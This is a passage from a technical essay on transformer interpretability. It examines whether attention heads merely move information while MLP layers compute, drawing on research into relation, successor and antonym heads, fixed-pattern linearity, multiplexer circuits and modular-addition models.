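They also tested whether the heads matter when the model runs. They asked each model for capitals, set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random. The table gives the results for the country-to-capital relation.

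| Model | Heads scoring at least 15% | Best head's score | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without the highest-scoring heads (number removed) | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 60 | 98% | 88% | 0% (38) | 86% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26 | 97% | 97% | 0% (45) | 96% |
| Pythia 12B | 31 | 97% | 97% | 0% (75) | 95% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5 | 49% | 89% | 22% (19) | 91% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26 | 87% | 84% | 29% (118) | 85% |

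In Phi-2, the sixth model, 17 heads passed. The effect of removing heads varied a good deal between relations. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing the heads for English to Spanish reduced accuracy only from 91% to 85%, and removing those for noun to pronoun did not reduce it.

By the same method, few heads are copiers. With $k$ set to 1, or 3 for Llama, Elhelo and Geva found 35 copying heads in GPT-2 xl, 9 in Pythia 12B and one among the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1 70B. More heads passed the test for names, including 71 in GPT-2 xl. These results are based on whether a token comes out at or near the top of the whole vocabulary. The figure of 10 heads out of 12 is based on a very different measure, whether tokens raise their own logits on average. A statement such as "most heads copy" therefore means little without a description of the test used.

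The relation scores can also mislead, because related words have similar vectors. A head that simply copied "France" would probably also raise the logit of "Paris", perhaps enough to put it in the top ten. The comparison with random matrices doesn't rule this out, because a random matrix copies nothing. In GPT-2 medium, many heads that earlier researchers had identified as copying names also passed the tests for country to capital, country to language and year to following year. Elhelo and Geva take this to mean that heads have several functions, which may well be right, but loose copying could produce the same result. The removal experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because an earlier MLP layer may have already written "Paris" into the stream at "France". In that case, the model would need a copying head to give the answer, even though the head stored no capitals.

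Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used a test that loose copying would fail. They looked for heads that turn an item into the next one in its series, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". A head succeeds on "Monday" only if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day, including "Monday". To count as a successor head, it must succeed on more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of series, among them numbers up to 200, months and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

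Their measurement runs each token through the embedding, the first MLP layer, $W_{OV}$ and $W_U$, so the result depends partly on the MLP layer. They examined one head of Pythia-1.4B to see what the MLP layer and the head each contribute. The first MLP layer gives tokens with the same last digit a shared direction, so "2", "32", "172" and even "February" share one. The head maps the direction for 2 to tokens that end in 3, and so on. This is again a lookup table, but its ten entries cover many numbers. To test the explanation, they took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the direction for 5 and added the one for 7, and the head then favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. The edits worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head has a general preference for larger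 numbers that the ten directions do not explain. The edits failed for days and letters.

In this circuit, the MLP layer prepares a convenient representation and the attention head maps Monday to Tuesday. This nearly reverses the division of labour in the slogan.

On 128 random passages of ordinary text, naming the next item in a series accounted for 38% of the head's improvement to prediction. It also helped with acronyms, where attention to "Defense" can help predict "OSD", and with predicting a later item in a series when the next one would be wrong. Plain copying was negligible in the cases where this head contributed more to the correct token than any other head.

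A case from a larger model concerns opposites. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est* with "grand". An earlier attribution graph for this prompt had shown influence passing from features for "small" to features for "large", and Anthropic's researchers guessed that some heads invert the meaning of what they carry. Kamath and colleagues then calculated how much each head contributed to these links. If $v_s$ is the direction for "small" and $v_t$ the direction for "large", a head's contribution is proportional to

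$$A_{ij}\;\, v_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, v_s,$$

which is the attention weight times the amount of "large" that comes out of the OV circuit when "small" goes in. A limited set of heads accounted for the links. When the researchers suppressed features for "opposite" at the position where the heads were collecting information, the model became less likely to answer "grand" and began to give "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible". So the inversion depends both on the OV circuits and on whether the context leads these heads to attend to "petit", which is a matter for the QK circuit.

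The case study uses one prompt and does not show that the same heads invert other adjectives. But Elhelo and Geva's results suggest that similar inversion is common. Between 5 and 15 heads per model passed their antonym test, and the best head in Pythia 6.9B covered 64% of the pairs.

The difference between copying and transforming affects how researchers search for heads. They often look for "retrieval heads", which fetch an answer from a long text, by finding heads that attend to the answer's location. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that this is enough if the model only has to repeat the words it finds. If the model has to word the answer differently, the OV circuit transforms what the head attends to, and methods based on attention weights miss the heads that do this. The paper's method instead measures what each head adds to the answer's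 logit.

### Whether lookup is movement

Suppose a head attends to "France" and writes "Paris". By the definitions in the table, it has carried and re-encoded something, but it has not copied anything or selected among items in the text, because "Paris" was not one of them. Whether it has "moved information" depends on what we mean by the phrase, though some reasons for each answer are better than others.

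One reason to call this movement is that the head treats "France" the same way in every text, as a fixed code would. Another is that the vector it writes means "Paris" only because $W_U$ turns it into a high score for that token. With a different $W_U$, the same vector could be just another way of writing "France".

The trouble with this argument is that the model has only one $W_U$. Someone who had the text but not the weights could learn that the text mentions France, but not what the capital of France is. That fact came from training, and if the head performs the lookup, the head's weights supply it. In this sense, the output contains something that the source position did not.

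It seems better to be consistent than to rely on either argument. The usual contrast between MLP and attention layers implies that an MLP layer does more than move information when it retrieves a capital. If so, it is hard to see why a head that retrieves one would only be moving information. Experiments by Nichani and colleagues make the distinction look even more arbitrary. They trained small transformers on facts about 32 subjects and 32 relations, and could shrink either the MLP layer or the attention layer, enlarge the other, and still get accuracy near 100%, as long as the attention layer remained large enough to find the relevant tokens.

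One can keep the slogan by calling both kinds of retrieval "movement", but then factual recall is no longer an example of something MLP layers do and attention doesn't. The real difference between the two memories is probably how they combine inputs. A linear memory looks up each input separately and adds the answers, as in the example with the two lists, whereas an MLP memory can respond to a subject and relation together.

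### "Where" and "what" in a trained model

People who describe attention as moving information usually assume that where a head attends and what it carries are separate. Different weights control the two, but training could still tie them together. For instance, a head that mostly attends to names might have an OV circuit that is useful for little else.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used multi-token transcoders to look for such a connection. A multi-token transcoder is a substitute for a layer, trained to imitate the layer's output using many features, only a few of which are active at once. It has three parts.

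1. At each source position, an encoder converts the stream vector into feature activations.
2. Each feature has its own list of numbers, which specifies a combination of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. The transcoder uses this combined pattern to carry the feature's activation to other positions.
3. At each receiving position, a decoder converts the activations back into a vector.

The patterns come from the original model, so the method does not explain them. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. They ask readers to treat this informal work like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

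Each transcoder feature combines a "what" with a "where". If the two were unrelated in the model, finding features without regard to attention and then sending them through the heads would presumably work as well. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with features from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the vector at one position and so has no information about movement. In a first comparison, they sent each autoencoder feature through the single head that moved it most. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, which the researchers counted as weak evidence that the "what" and the "where" are coupled.

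In a second comparison, an autoencoder alone determined the features, and a separate decoder learned to predict the attention output from them, with one head per feature. These features were much harder to interpret. The hybrid was somewhat more accurate than an ordinary one-head transcoder when very few features were active, but otherwise about as accurate or substantially worse. The paper concludes that "where" and "what" are likely coupled. This is plausible, but features trained for one purpose often do worse at another, so some of the gap might have appeared without any coupling.

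The results also raise doubts about whether a single head is the right unit for describing movement. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The model seems to spread a single movement of information over several heads.

Features that attend only to the present token are stronger evidence against the slogan. They were common when the transcoder imitated an attention and MLP pair, as expected, since MLP layers work in place. But some remained when it imitated the attention output alone, which Jermyn and colleagues take as evidence that attention heads do some purely local computation. They report many fewer of these features but give no figure, so the amount could be small. But the features carry nothing from one position to another, and they are not just the unavoidable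 traces that softmax leaves.

Another common kind of feature attends to the present token and negatively to the one before it. No single head can do this, because its weights are all positive, but a layer can. If one head attends to the present token with the matrix $W$ and another attends to the previous token with $-W$, their outputs add up to

$$W x_i - W x_{i-1} = W\,(x_i - x_{i-1}).$$

Jermyn and colleagues are not sure what these features are for, but suggest they may resemble the edge detectors of image models, which respond where neighbouring parts of a picture differ. Each of the two heads in the formula only re-encodes what it attends to, but the layer writes the difference between two tokens.

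## What "computing" can mean, and whether fixed-pattern linearity rules it out

An attention layer that writes the difference between two neighbouring tokens has done some arithmetic. Some people would call that computing, while others would say that adding and subtracting are too simple to count. To support the slogan, a definition of "compute" must include what MLP layers do and exclude what attention heads do, and such a definition is hard to find.

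### Candidate meanings

People who contrast computing with moving could have any of these in mind:

- Anything other than copying. A layer computes if its output is not simply one of its inputs.
- A nonlinear function. A linear function handles each input separately and adds the results, so a layer computes only if one input can change the effect of another.
- Branching. A layer computes if the value of one piece of data determines what happens to another, as in an if-then rule.
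- Making something readable. A layer computes if a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream now gives an answer that no weighted sum gave before.

Defining computing as "anything other than copying" is too broad to support the claim that attention only moves information, because $W_{OV}$ re-encodes whatever a head attends to. The other three definitions look more promising for that claim, since a head with a frozen attention pattern is linear and cannot branch.

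It is tempting to say instead that computing creates new information, whereas moving only passes on what already exists. Let $X$ be the table of stream vectors before a layer, $t(X)$ the table after it, and $Y$ anything one might want to know about the text, such as its language or its next word. By a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y),$$

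where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The theorem covers every function $t$, so neither kind of layer adds information about the text.

The layers do not seem to lose any information either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer language model turns different texts into different internal vectors, both before and after training. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two texts that produced the same vector, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from a model's hidden activations.

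The result changes if we count information at one position instead of in the whole table. An attention head can give the position of "creature" information about "scared" that was not there before, but an MLP layer can never add information to a position. By this count, the slogan would hold only if the reverse were true.

This holds even when a head supplies a fact from its weights, as when it turns "France" into "Paris". Mutual information measures what a reader could learn by applying any function to the data, including a lookup in a list of capitals, and such a reader can learn no more from "Paris" than from "France".

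Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal reader with a limited one. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the reader may use. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, that the reader can achieve by predicting $Y$ from $X$. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for a reader who does not see $X$. The usable information is the difference:

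$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

An encrypted message contains as much mutual information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, but almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the cipher. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though, by the data processing inequality, no processing of the message can increase its mutual information with the plans.

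If the reader can use only linear predictions with a fixed spread of errors, usable information amounts to the variance in $Y$ that a linear regression explains. Making $Y$ more readable then means increasing that explained variance. Suppose the stream holds two random bits, $a$ and $b$, and $Y$ is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. XOR is uncorrelated with either bit, so a regression on $a$ and $b$ explains none of its variance. If a layer adds the product $ab$ to the stream, the weighted sum $a + b - 2ab$ equals XOR, and the regression explains all of its variance. The mutual information between the stream and $Y$ is one bit both before and after.

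### Devices that only route

A multiplexer is an electronic switch with two data inputs, $p$ and $q$, and a selector, $s$. It outputs $p$ if the selector is 0 and $q$ if it is 1:

$$\text{mux}(s;\,p,q) = (1-s)\,p + s\,q.$$

The switch never alters the data, and its output is linear in $p$ and $q$ when the selector is fixed, so it is about as pure an example of moving information as one could find.

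Now connect the data inputs to the constants 1 and 0, and use a bit $b$ as the selector. The output is $1-b$, which is NOT $b$. A second multiplexer, with $a$ as its selector, can output $b$ when $a$ is 0 and NOT $b$ when $a$ is 1:

$$\text{mux}\big(a;\;b,\;\text{mux}(b;\,1,0)\big) = a \text{ XOR } b.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Output of the inner multiplexer | Output of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
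| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

AND is $\text{mux}(a;\,0,b)$, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. NOT and AND are enough to build any function from bits to bits, so multiplexers can do whatever a circuit of ordinary logic gates can do.

Each part of the XOR circuit only passes on one of its inputs, yet the whole circuit is nonlinear, branches, and makes readable a value that was not readable before. It works because $b$ is data in one place and a selector in another. If we record the selectors when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0 and then freeze them, the circuit always outputs 1. Changing $b$ to 1 should change the output to 0, but the frozen circuit still outputs 1.

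Stephen Dolan, in *mov is Turing-complete* (2013), took this idea much further. The mov instruction of x86 processors, the family found in many desktop computers, copies a number from one place to another or loads a constant. Dolan proved that a program made of mov instructions, plus one unconditional jump back to the start, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. (As usual in such proofs, the memory has to be unlimited.)

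The mov instruction can't compare two numbers, so the program uses the numbers as addresses and compares those by writing to them. It writes 0 to the first address and 1 to the second, then reads the first. If the addresses are the same, the 1 has replaced the 0, and the program reads 1. Otherwise it reads 0.

To select one of two values, the program writes them into memory cells $N$ and $N+1$, then reads the cell whose address is $N$ plus the result of the comparison. This is a multiplexer, and Dolan also uses it to compute NOT by writing the constants 1 and 0 into the cells.

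These two tricks are enough for the whole simulation. The program goes through the Turing machine's rules one at a time, checks whether each applies, and uses selections to update the tape and the state. It runs the same instructions for every rule. If a rule does not apply, the selections write back the old values.

Dolan calls branching "a fundamental aspect of computation". The mov program has no conditional jumps and performs the same operations on every pass, but it gets the effect of branching by reading from different addresses. So the fact that a transformer performs the same multiplications on every text does not prove that an attention head cannot branch.

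Those addresses have to depend on the data. If every address were a constant, each instruction would copy from one fixed place to another, and the program could only rearrange, duplicate or overwrite its input. Freezing a head's attention pattern has much the same effect.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and no loop within a single prediction, so Dolan's theorem does not show that attention is Turing-complete. But both examples show that a system can compute even if each of its parts only moves data.

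### The argument from linearity

Fixed-pattern linearity seems to offer a more direct argument for the slogan:

1. An attention head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed.
2. Anything that is linear once its control signal is fixed only moves information.
3. Therefore, attention heads only move information.

Premise 1 is true of the standard design, so the conclusion follows if premise 2 is also true. A defender could accept that circuits of multiplexers compute and still apply premise 2 to each multiplexer, by attributing the XOR to the wiring. This defence is less attractive for MLP layers, which are supposed to do the computing.

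A ReLU neuron multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 if it is not. If we place these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix $D(x_i)$ and leave out the biases, the layer's formula becomes

$$m_i = W_2\, D(x_i)\, W_1\, x_i.$$

With the on/off mask $D$ fixed, the layer multiplies its input by a constant matrix and, if it has biases, adds a constant vector. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, one receiving $x$ and the other $-x$, and adds their outputs to get the absolute value of $x$. When $x$ is 3, only the first neuron is active, so the layer with that mask frozen returns its input. Given $-3$, the real layer outputs 3 and the frozen one outputs $-3$.

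Gated MLP layers, such as those in Llama 3, behave in the same way. They calculate two lists of numbers from the stream vector and multiply them entry by entry:

$$m_i = W_2\big(\text{SiLU}(W x_i) \odot Z x_i\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $W$, $Z$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices. If the gate $\text{SiLU}(W x_i)$ is fixed, only $Z x_i$ still varies, so the output is linear in $x_i$.

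Premise 2 therefore implies that MLP layers also only move information. This supports the slogan's claim about attention but contradicts its claim about MLP layers.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this treatment to entire language models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. On a given text, Golden held constant the attention patterns, the nonlinear factors in the MLP layers and the divisors in the normalisation steps. The model's final vector is then a sum with one matrix for each token:

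$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i^{0}.$$

This sum matched the real output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The ordinary derivatives of the model, which let the patterns and gates vary, did not reproduce the output. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most", and the strongest output directions of the matrices often decoded to "most" or "one".

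The matrices are valid only for the exact text that produced them, so Golden has to calculate a new set for every other text. Even a small change to the input vectors spoils the match. Applied to this result, premise 2 implies that Llama 3 does no computing, which nobody would conclude.

The premise has an even more basic problem, which is that almost any function becomes linear if one fixes enough of it. For any function $f$ whose output is a vector, and any input $x$ that isn't zero,

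$$f(x) = \left[\frac{f(x)\,x^{\top}}{x^{\top}x}\right] x.$$

If we call the bracket a control signal and hold it constant, the rest is a linear map, however complicated $f$ is. Fixed-pattern linearity is informative about attention only because the pattern is such a limited control signal. It has one number for each pair of positions, and everything else in the formula is the same for every text.

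### What separates a pattern from a gate

MLP layers are linear once their gates are fixed, which seems to contradict Elhage and colleagues, who write that because of the GeLU function "we can't linearize through MLP layers as we did attention layers". GeLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, whereas ReLU multiplies by exactly 0 or 1. But attention weights are also between 0 and 1, and one can record and freeze GeLU's multipliers just as easily.

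Their remark makes more sense as advice about how to study a model. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the rest of a head is a single matrix that applies to every position of every text, so a researcher can study it once. An MLP layer with fixed gates is also a matrix, but a different one at each position, so a researcher who studies those matrices learns little about how the layer will process another text. Elhage and colleagues therefore recommend finding out what individual neurons represent. They managed this mainly for neurons about 5% of the way through a model. These neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

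Freezing attention differs from freezing neurons because of what each frozen number controls, not because attention has fewer of them. An attention weight scales a whole vector from one position, after a matrix that all positions share, while a neuron's multiplier scales only that neuron's own contribution, which always points in the same direction. In a layer pair with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, each head calculates 256 weights at position 256, so the attention layer has 3,072 weights to freeze, the same as the number of neurons.

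Someone could revise premise 2 accordingly, to say that a layer merely moves information if it applies the same linear map to every source and uses its control signal only to set how much it draws from each. Heads satisfy this condition and MLP layers do not, so the argument no longer proves too much. However, the revised premise is a definition of "moving", close to the combination of re-encoding and selecting. A multiplexer also satisfies it, and two multiplexers are enough to compute XOR. Under this definition, heads do merely move information, but that doesn't imply that they don't compute.

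### A head that reproduces an MLP neuron

The 2023 proof that attention heads can implement an MLP layer gives an example of a head that computes the same function as a neuron. The neuron uses the SiLU activation function. Its input is $z = w \cdot x_i$, where $w$ is its row of $W_1$, and it adds $z\,\sigma(z)$ times its column of $W_2$ to the layer's output.

The head needs a constant token in the text, whose vector is always the same, and a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and that token.

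1. The QK circuit gives the position itself a score of $z$ and the constant token a score of 0. The query is $z$, and the key is 1 for ordinary tokens and 0 for the constant one.

2. Softmax turns the two scores into weights. The weight on the position itself is

$$\frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+e^{0}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = \sigma(z).$$

3. The value is $z$ at the position itself and 0 at the constant token, so the weighted sum is

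$$\sigma(z)\cdot z + \big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\cdot 0 = z\,\sigma(z).$$

4. $W_O$ multiplies this number by the neuron's column of $W_2$, and the model adds the result to the stream.

| $z$ | Weight on the position itself | Head's weighted sum | Weighted sum minus $z/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.762 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.269 | −0.269 | 0.231 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −0.238 | 0.762 |

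The weighted sum is exactly what the SiLU neuron would produce. The last column shows that the head also lets a later layer use a subtraction to measure how far $z$ is from zero in either direction, which no multiple of $z$ alone could do.

If we freeze the head's pattern at $z = 2$, the head multiplies every input by 0.881. The neuron does the same if we freeze its multiplier at that point. So if "computing" refers to the function that a layer carries out, either both the neuron and the head compute or neither does. Someone who says that the neuron computes and the head moves information must be using the words to describe something else, such as the parts the function is built from.

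Because a head has separate weights for scores and values, it can also use one quantity to control another. Suppose the stream contains the bits $a$ and $b$ at some position. If the score is $20(a - \tfrac{1}{2})$ and the value is $b$, the position's attention weight on itself is 0.00005 when $a$ is 0 and 0.99995 when $a$ is 1. The head's output is then almost exactly $ab$, the product that makes XOR readable. The head acts as a multiplexer that uses $a$ to select between the constant 0 and $b$.

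The proof uses an unusual mask, since an ordinary head can attend to every earlier position, but suitable weights can imitate any mask almost perfectly. One method is to give each position an identifying code in the stream and use it to add a large number to the two permitted scores. This keeps the ratio between their weights the same and shrinks all other weights. Adding 20, for instance, shrinks the others by a factor of nearly 500 million relative to these two. However, the codes take up space in the stream.

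A better objection is that the conversion needs a separate head for every neuron. This is a good reason not to describe the heads of trained models as neurons, but it does not show that the form of attention prevents a head from doing what a neuron does.

One ingredient of the construction also occurs in ordinary models, namely a default token with a small value vector. If a head divides its weight between this token and one other source $j$, and the default token's value is close to zero, its output is approximately

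$$\sigma(s_{ij} - s_{i,\text{default}})\; W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

This is a sigmoid gate on everything the head carries from $j$. It is an empirical question whether trained heads often set the gate to intermediate values or mostly keep it open or shut.

### MLP layers as attention over stored vectors

Researchers have also made the comparison in the opposite direction, describing MLP layers in terms usually reserved for attention. As *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes, the original transformer authors had already pointed out this reading in 2017. If $k_n$ is the $n$th row of $W_1$ and $v_n$ the $n$th column of $W_2$, an MLP layer without biases adds

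$$m_i = \sum_n \text{ReLU}(k_n \cdot x_i)\; v_n.$$

The stream vector acts as a query. The feed-forward layer compares it with a list of keys and adds up the corresponding values, each weighted by how well its key matches. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) points out that replacing ReLU with softmax would give exactly the formula of an earlier kind of neural memory, which is attention over a fixed list. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still interprets the layer this way, calling it a knowledge retrieval module.

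Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues built models on this idea in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019). They removed the MLP layers and gave each attention head an extra list of learned keys and values that stays the same for every text. A single softmax then divides the head's attention weight between the tokens of the text and these stored vectors.

Their large model had 36 layers, with 2,048 stored pairs per head. On enwik8, a benchmark in which models predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, it scored 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters. A comparable transformer with MLP layers needed 209 million parameters for the same score. On a similar benchmark, text8, the larger transformer was slightly ahead, at 1.07 against 1.08. (Lower is better.)

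Removing the stored vectors made performance much worse, so the model still needs something that serves the function of the MLP layers. How the vectors were built in also mattered. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept separate MLP layers and only replaced ReLU with softmax, the model performed worse than the merged design with the same number of parameters. The two formulas are therefore similar but not interchangeable in training.

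In the merged design, one head applies the same formula to earlier tokens and stored vectors at once. It would be odd to say that the head moves information to the extent that its weight falls on tokens and computes to the extent that its weight falls on stored vectors. It is reasonable to distinguish the two by source, since the tokens come from the text and the stored vectors come from training, but that distinction leaves open whether using either is computing.

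Geva and colleagues examined the stored keys and values in an ordinary transformer with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing identified at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while in the upper layers they were more often about meaning, such as passages about television shows.

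The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's value promoted most matched the next word of the neuron's top passage in up to 3.5% of cases, a small share but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. In the lower layers, the two almost never matched, perhaps because values there do not use the same encoding as the final output.

Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of each of its neurons. The layer produced these predictions just by adding up the weighted vectors stored in its neurons. If this makes an MLP layer more than a retrieval device, the same must be true of a head that blends the values of several tokens, or of an attention layer that adds the outputs of several heads.

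### Verdicts by meaning

No candidate definition of computing includes MLP layers but excludes ordinary, unfrozen attention heads. The table shows what each component can do with suitable weights, but a particular head may do less. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token has a nearly constant attention pattern even in an ordinary run, so the "frozen" column describes it fairly well.

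| Meaning of "compute" | Head with a frozen pattern | Head in an ordinary run | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds information about the text, counted over all positions | No | No | No |
| Does something other than copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applies a nonlinear function | No | Yes | Yes |
| Branches on data | No | Yes, usually by degrees | Yes, often by degrees |
| Makes something linearly readable | Only for a reader limited to one position | Yes | Yes |

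## Whether the softmax pattern computes

A head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed, so any nonlinearity must come from how it produces the pattern. One source is the softmax, which makes every weight depend on every visible score. If the score of position $k$ rises by a small $\varepsilon$, its own weight rises by about $A_k(1-A_k)\,\varepsilon$, and the weight of each other position $j$ falls by about $A_jA_k\,\varepsilon$. A position can therefore lose weight even though its own score has not changed. Whether this competition between positions counts as computation is easiest to judge in a model that has almost no other way to compute.

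### A head that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one single-head attention layer and no MLP layer. On average, the models are right 99.92% of the time.

The researchers worked out the method from the model's weights. A number's score hardly depends on which token is attending. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, so 8 gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of 7, whatever else is in the list. The OV circuit copies the attended number. Full attention to a number raises that number's logit about 22 more than it raises the average other logit. The order of the list is almost irrelevant, and accuracy stayed the same when the researchers deleted the position-dependent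 part of the scores.

They also tested this explanation unusually strictly, by using it to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. A brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible lists. Another proof checks the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path separately, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations. Proofs that rely more on the explanation need even fewer operations but guarantee only about 70% or less, so the explanation leaves out some of what the weights do.

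Suppose the list is 3, 7, 5 and each score is twice the number. The scores are 6, 14 and 10, and the softmax turns them into weights of about 0.0003, 0.982 and 0.018. The OV circuit copies mostly from the 7, so 7 gets the highest logit. If the 3 becomes a 9, the head moves most of its weight to the 9 and the answer changes to 9. If the pattern were frozen at the original weights, the 9 would get a weight of only 0.0003 and the answer would still be 7.

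The softmax only approximates a maximum, and the approximation has to be good enough for the task. In the trained models, a 7 alongside three 6s gets about 53% of the weight, and the 6s share the rest. If the scores rose by less than 1.10 from each number to the next, the 6s would together outweigh the 7, and a head that copied all numbers equally strongly would give the wrong answer.

One answer is that no part of the head found the maximum, because the head only selected an item that was already there. The 7 was in the list, its score would have been 14 in any list, and the OV circuit copied it. Another answer is that the softmax found the maximum by comparing all the numbers. Whether 7 is the largest depends on the other numbers, and neither its vector nor its score shows whether the list also contains a 9. Its attention weight of 0.982 does show this, and the softmax is the first step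 at which the numbers affect one another.

These answers are compatible, since one describes what the head delivers and the other describes how the head selects it. But if the whole process counts as moving information, then moving information can include finding a maximum, which is a nonlinear function of the list.

A better objection is that the comparison might happen after the head, when the model picks the highest logit. For example, a head could attend equally to every number, with an OV circuit that raises each number's own logit by 1 and lowers the logit of every smaller number by 10. For the list 3, 7, 5, the totals are 1 for 7, −9 for 5, −19 for 3 and 0 for everything above 7, so the model answers 7 with a constant attention pattern. With a wide enough residual stream, some setting of the weights would do this. Gross and colleagues found empirically that the models they trained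 do most of the comparing in the softmax instead.

### How a pattern multiplies

A pattern can also multiply something from one token by something from another. Take a text of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, and a head at the second position. Let $s$ be the score of the first position minus the score of the second, and let $v_a$ and $v_b$ be numbers that the OV circuit reads from the two tokens. With only two positions, the softmax is a sigmoid, so the output is

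$$\sigma(s)\,v_a + \big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,v_b .$$

If $s$ depends on $b$, the first term is a function of $b$ multiplied by a function of $a$. When $s$ is small, $\sigma(s)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{4}$. (For $s = 0.4$, the exact value is 0.599 and the approximation gives 0.6.) The output is then roughly

$$\frac{v_a+v_b}{2} + \frac{s\,(v_a - v_b)}{4}.$$

A constant, even pattern would produce the first part, the plain average. The second part contains the product $s\,v_a$, which exists only because the pattern varies with the text. The head that reproduced a SiLU neuron used the same sigmoid, but both factors in its product came from one token.

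### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers disagree about whether models trained on modular addition use this ability. This toy task works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In these experiments the clock has 59 hours.

Models trained on this task often arrange the numbers in a circle, so that the vector for $a$ contains $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for some frequency $w$. One way to add two numbers is then to add their angles, using identities such as

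$$\cos\big(w(a+b)\big) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Each term multiplies a number from one token by a number from the other. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock and argues that attention does the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had already reported the method in a standard one-layer transformer.

Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with a constant attention pattern, which cannot multiply in this way, and these learned the task too. They proposed that such models use a different method, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is in the direction of 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is in the opposite direction, at 195°, and doubling that gives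 390°, which is again 30°.

Averaging needs only a constant pattern, and the MLP layer can do the doubling. It relies on the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

where each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. The weakness of the Pizza is with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Models make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies.

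Two measurements distinguished a model with learnable attention from one with constant attention. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. In the Pizza, only the sum of the vectors matters, so the responses should be the same. Gradient symmetricity was 33.36% with learnable attention and 99.37% with constant attention. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on how far apart the two numbers are, as it should in the Pizza, and can reach 1 if the distance does not matter. Distance irrelevance was 0.85 with learnable attention and 0.17 with constant attention.

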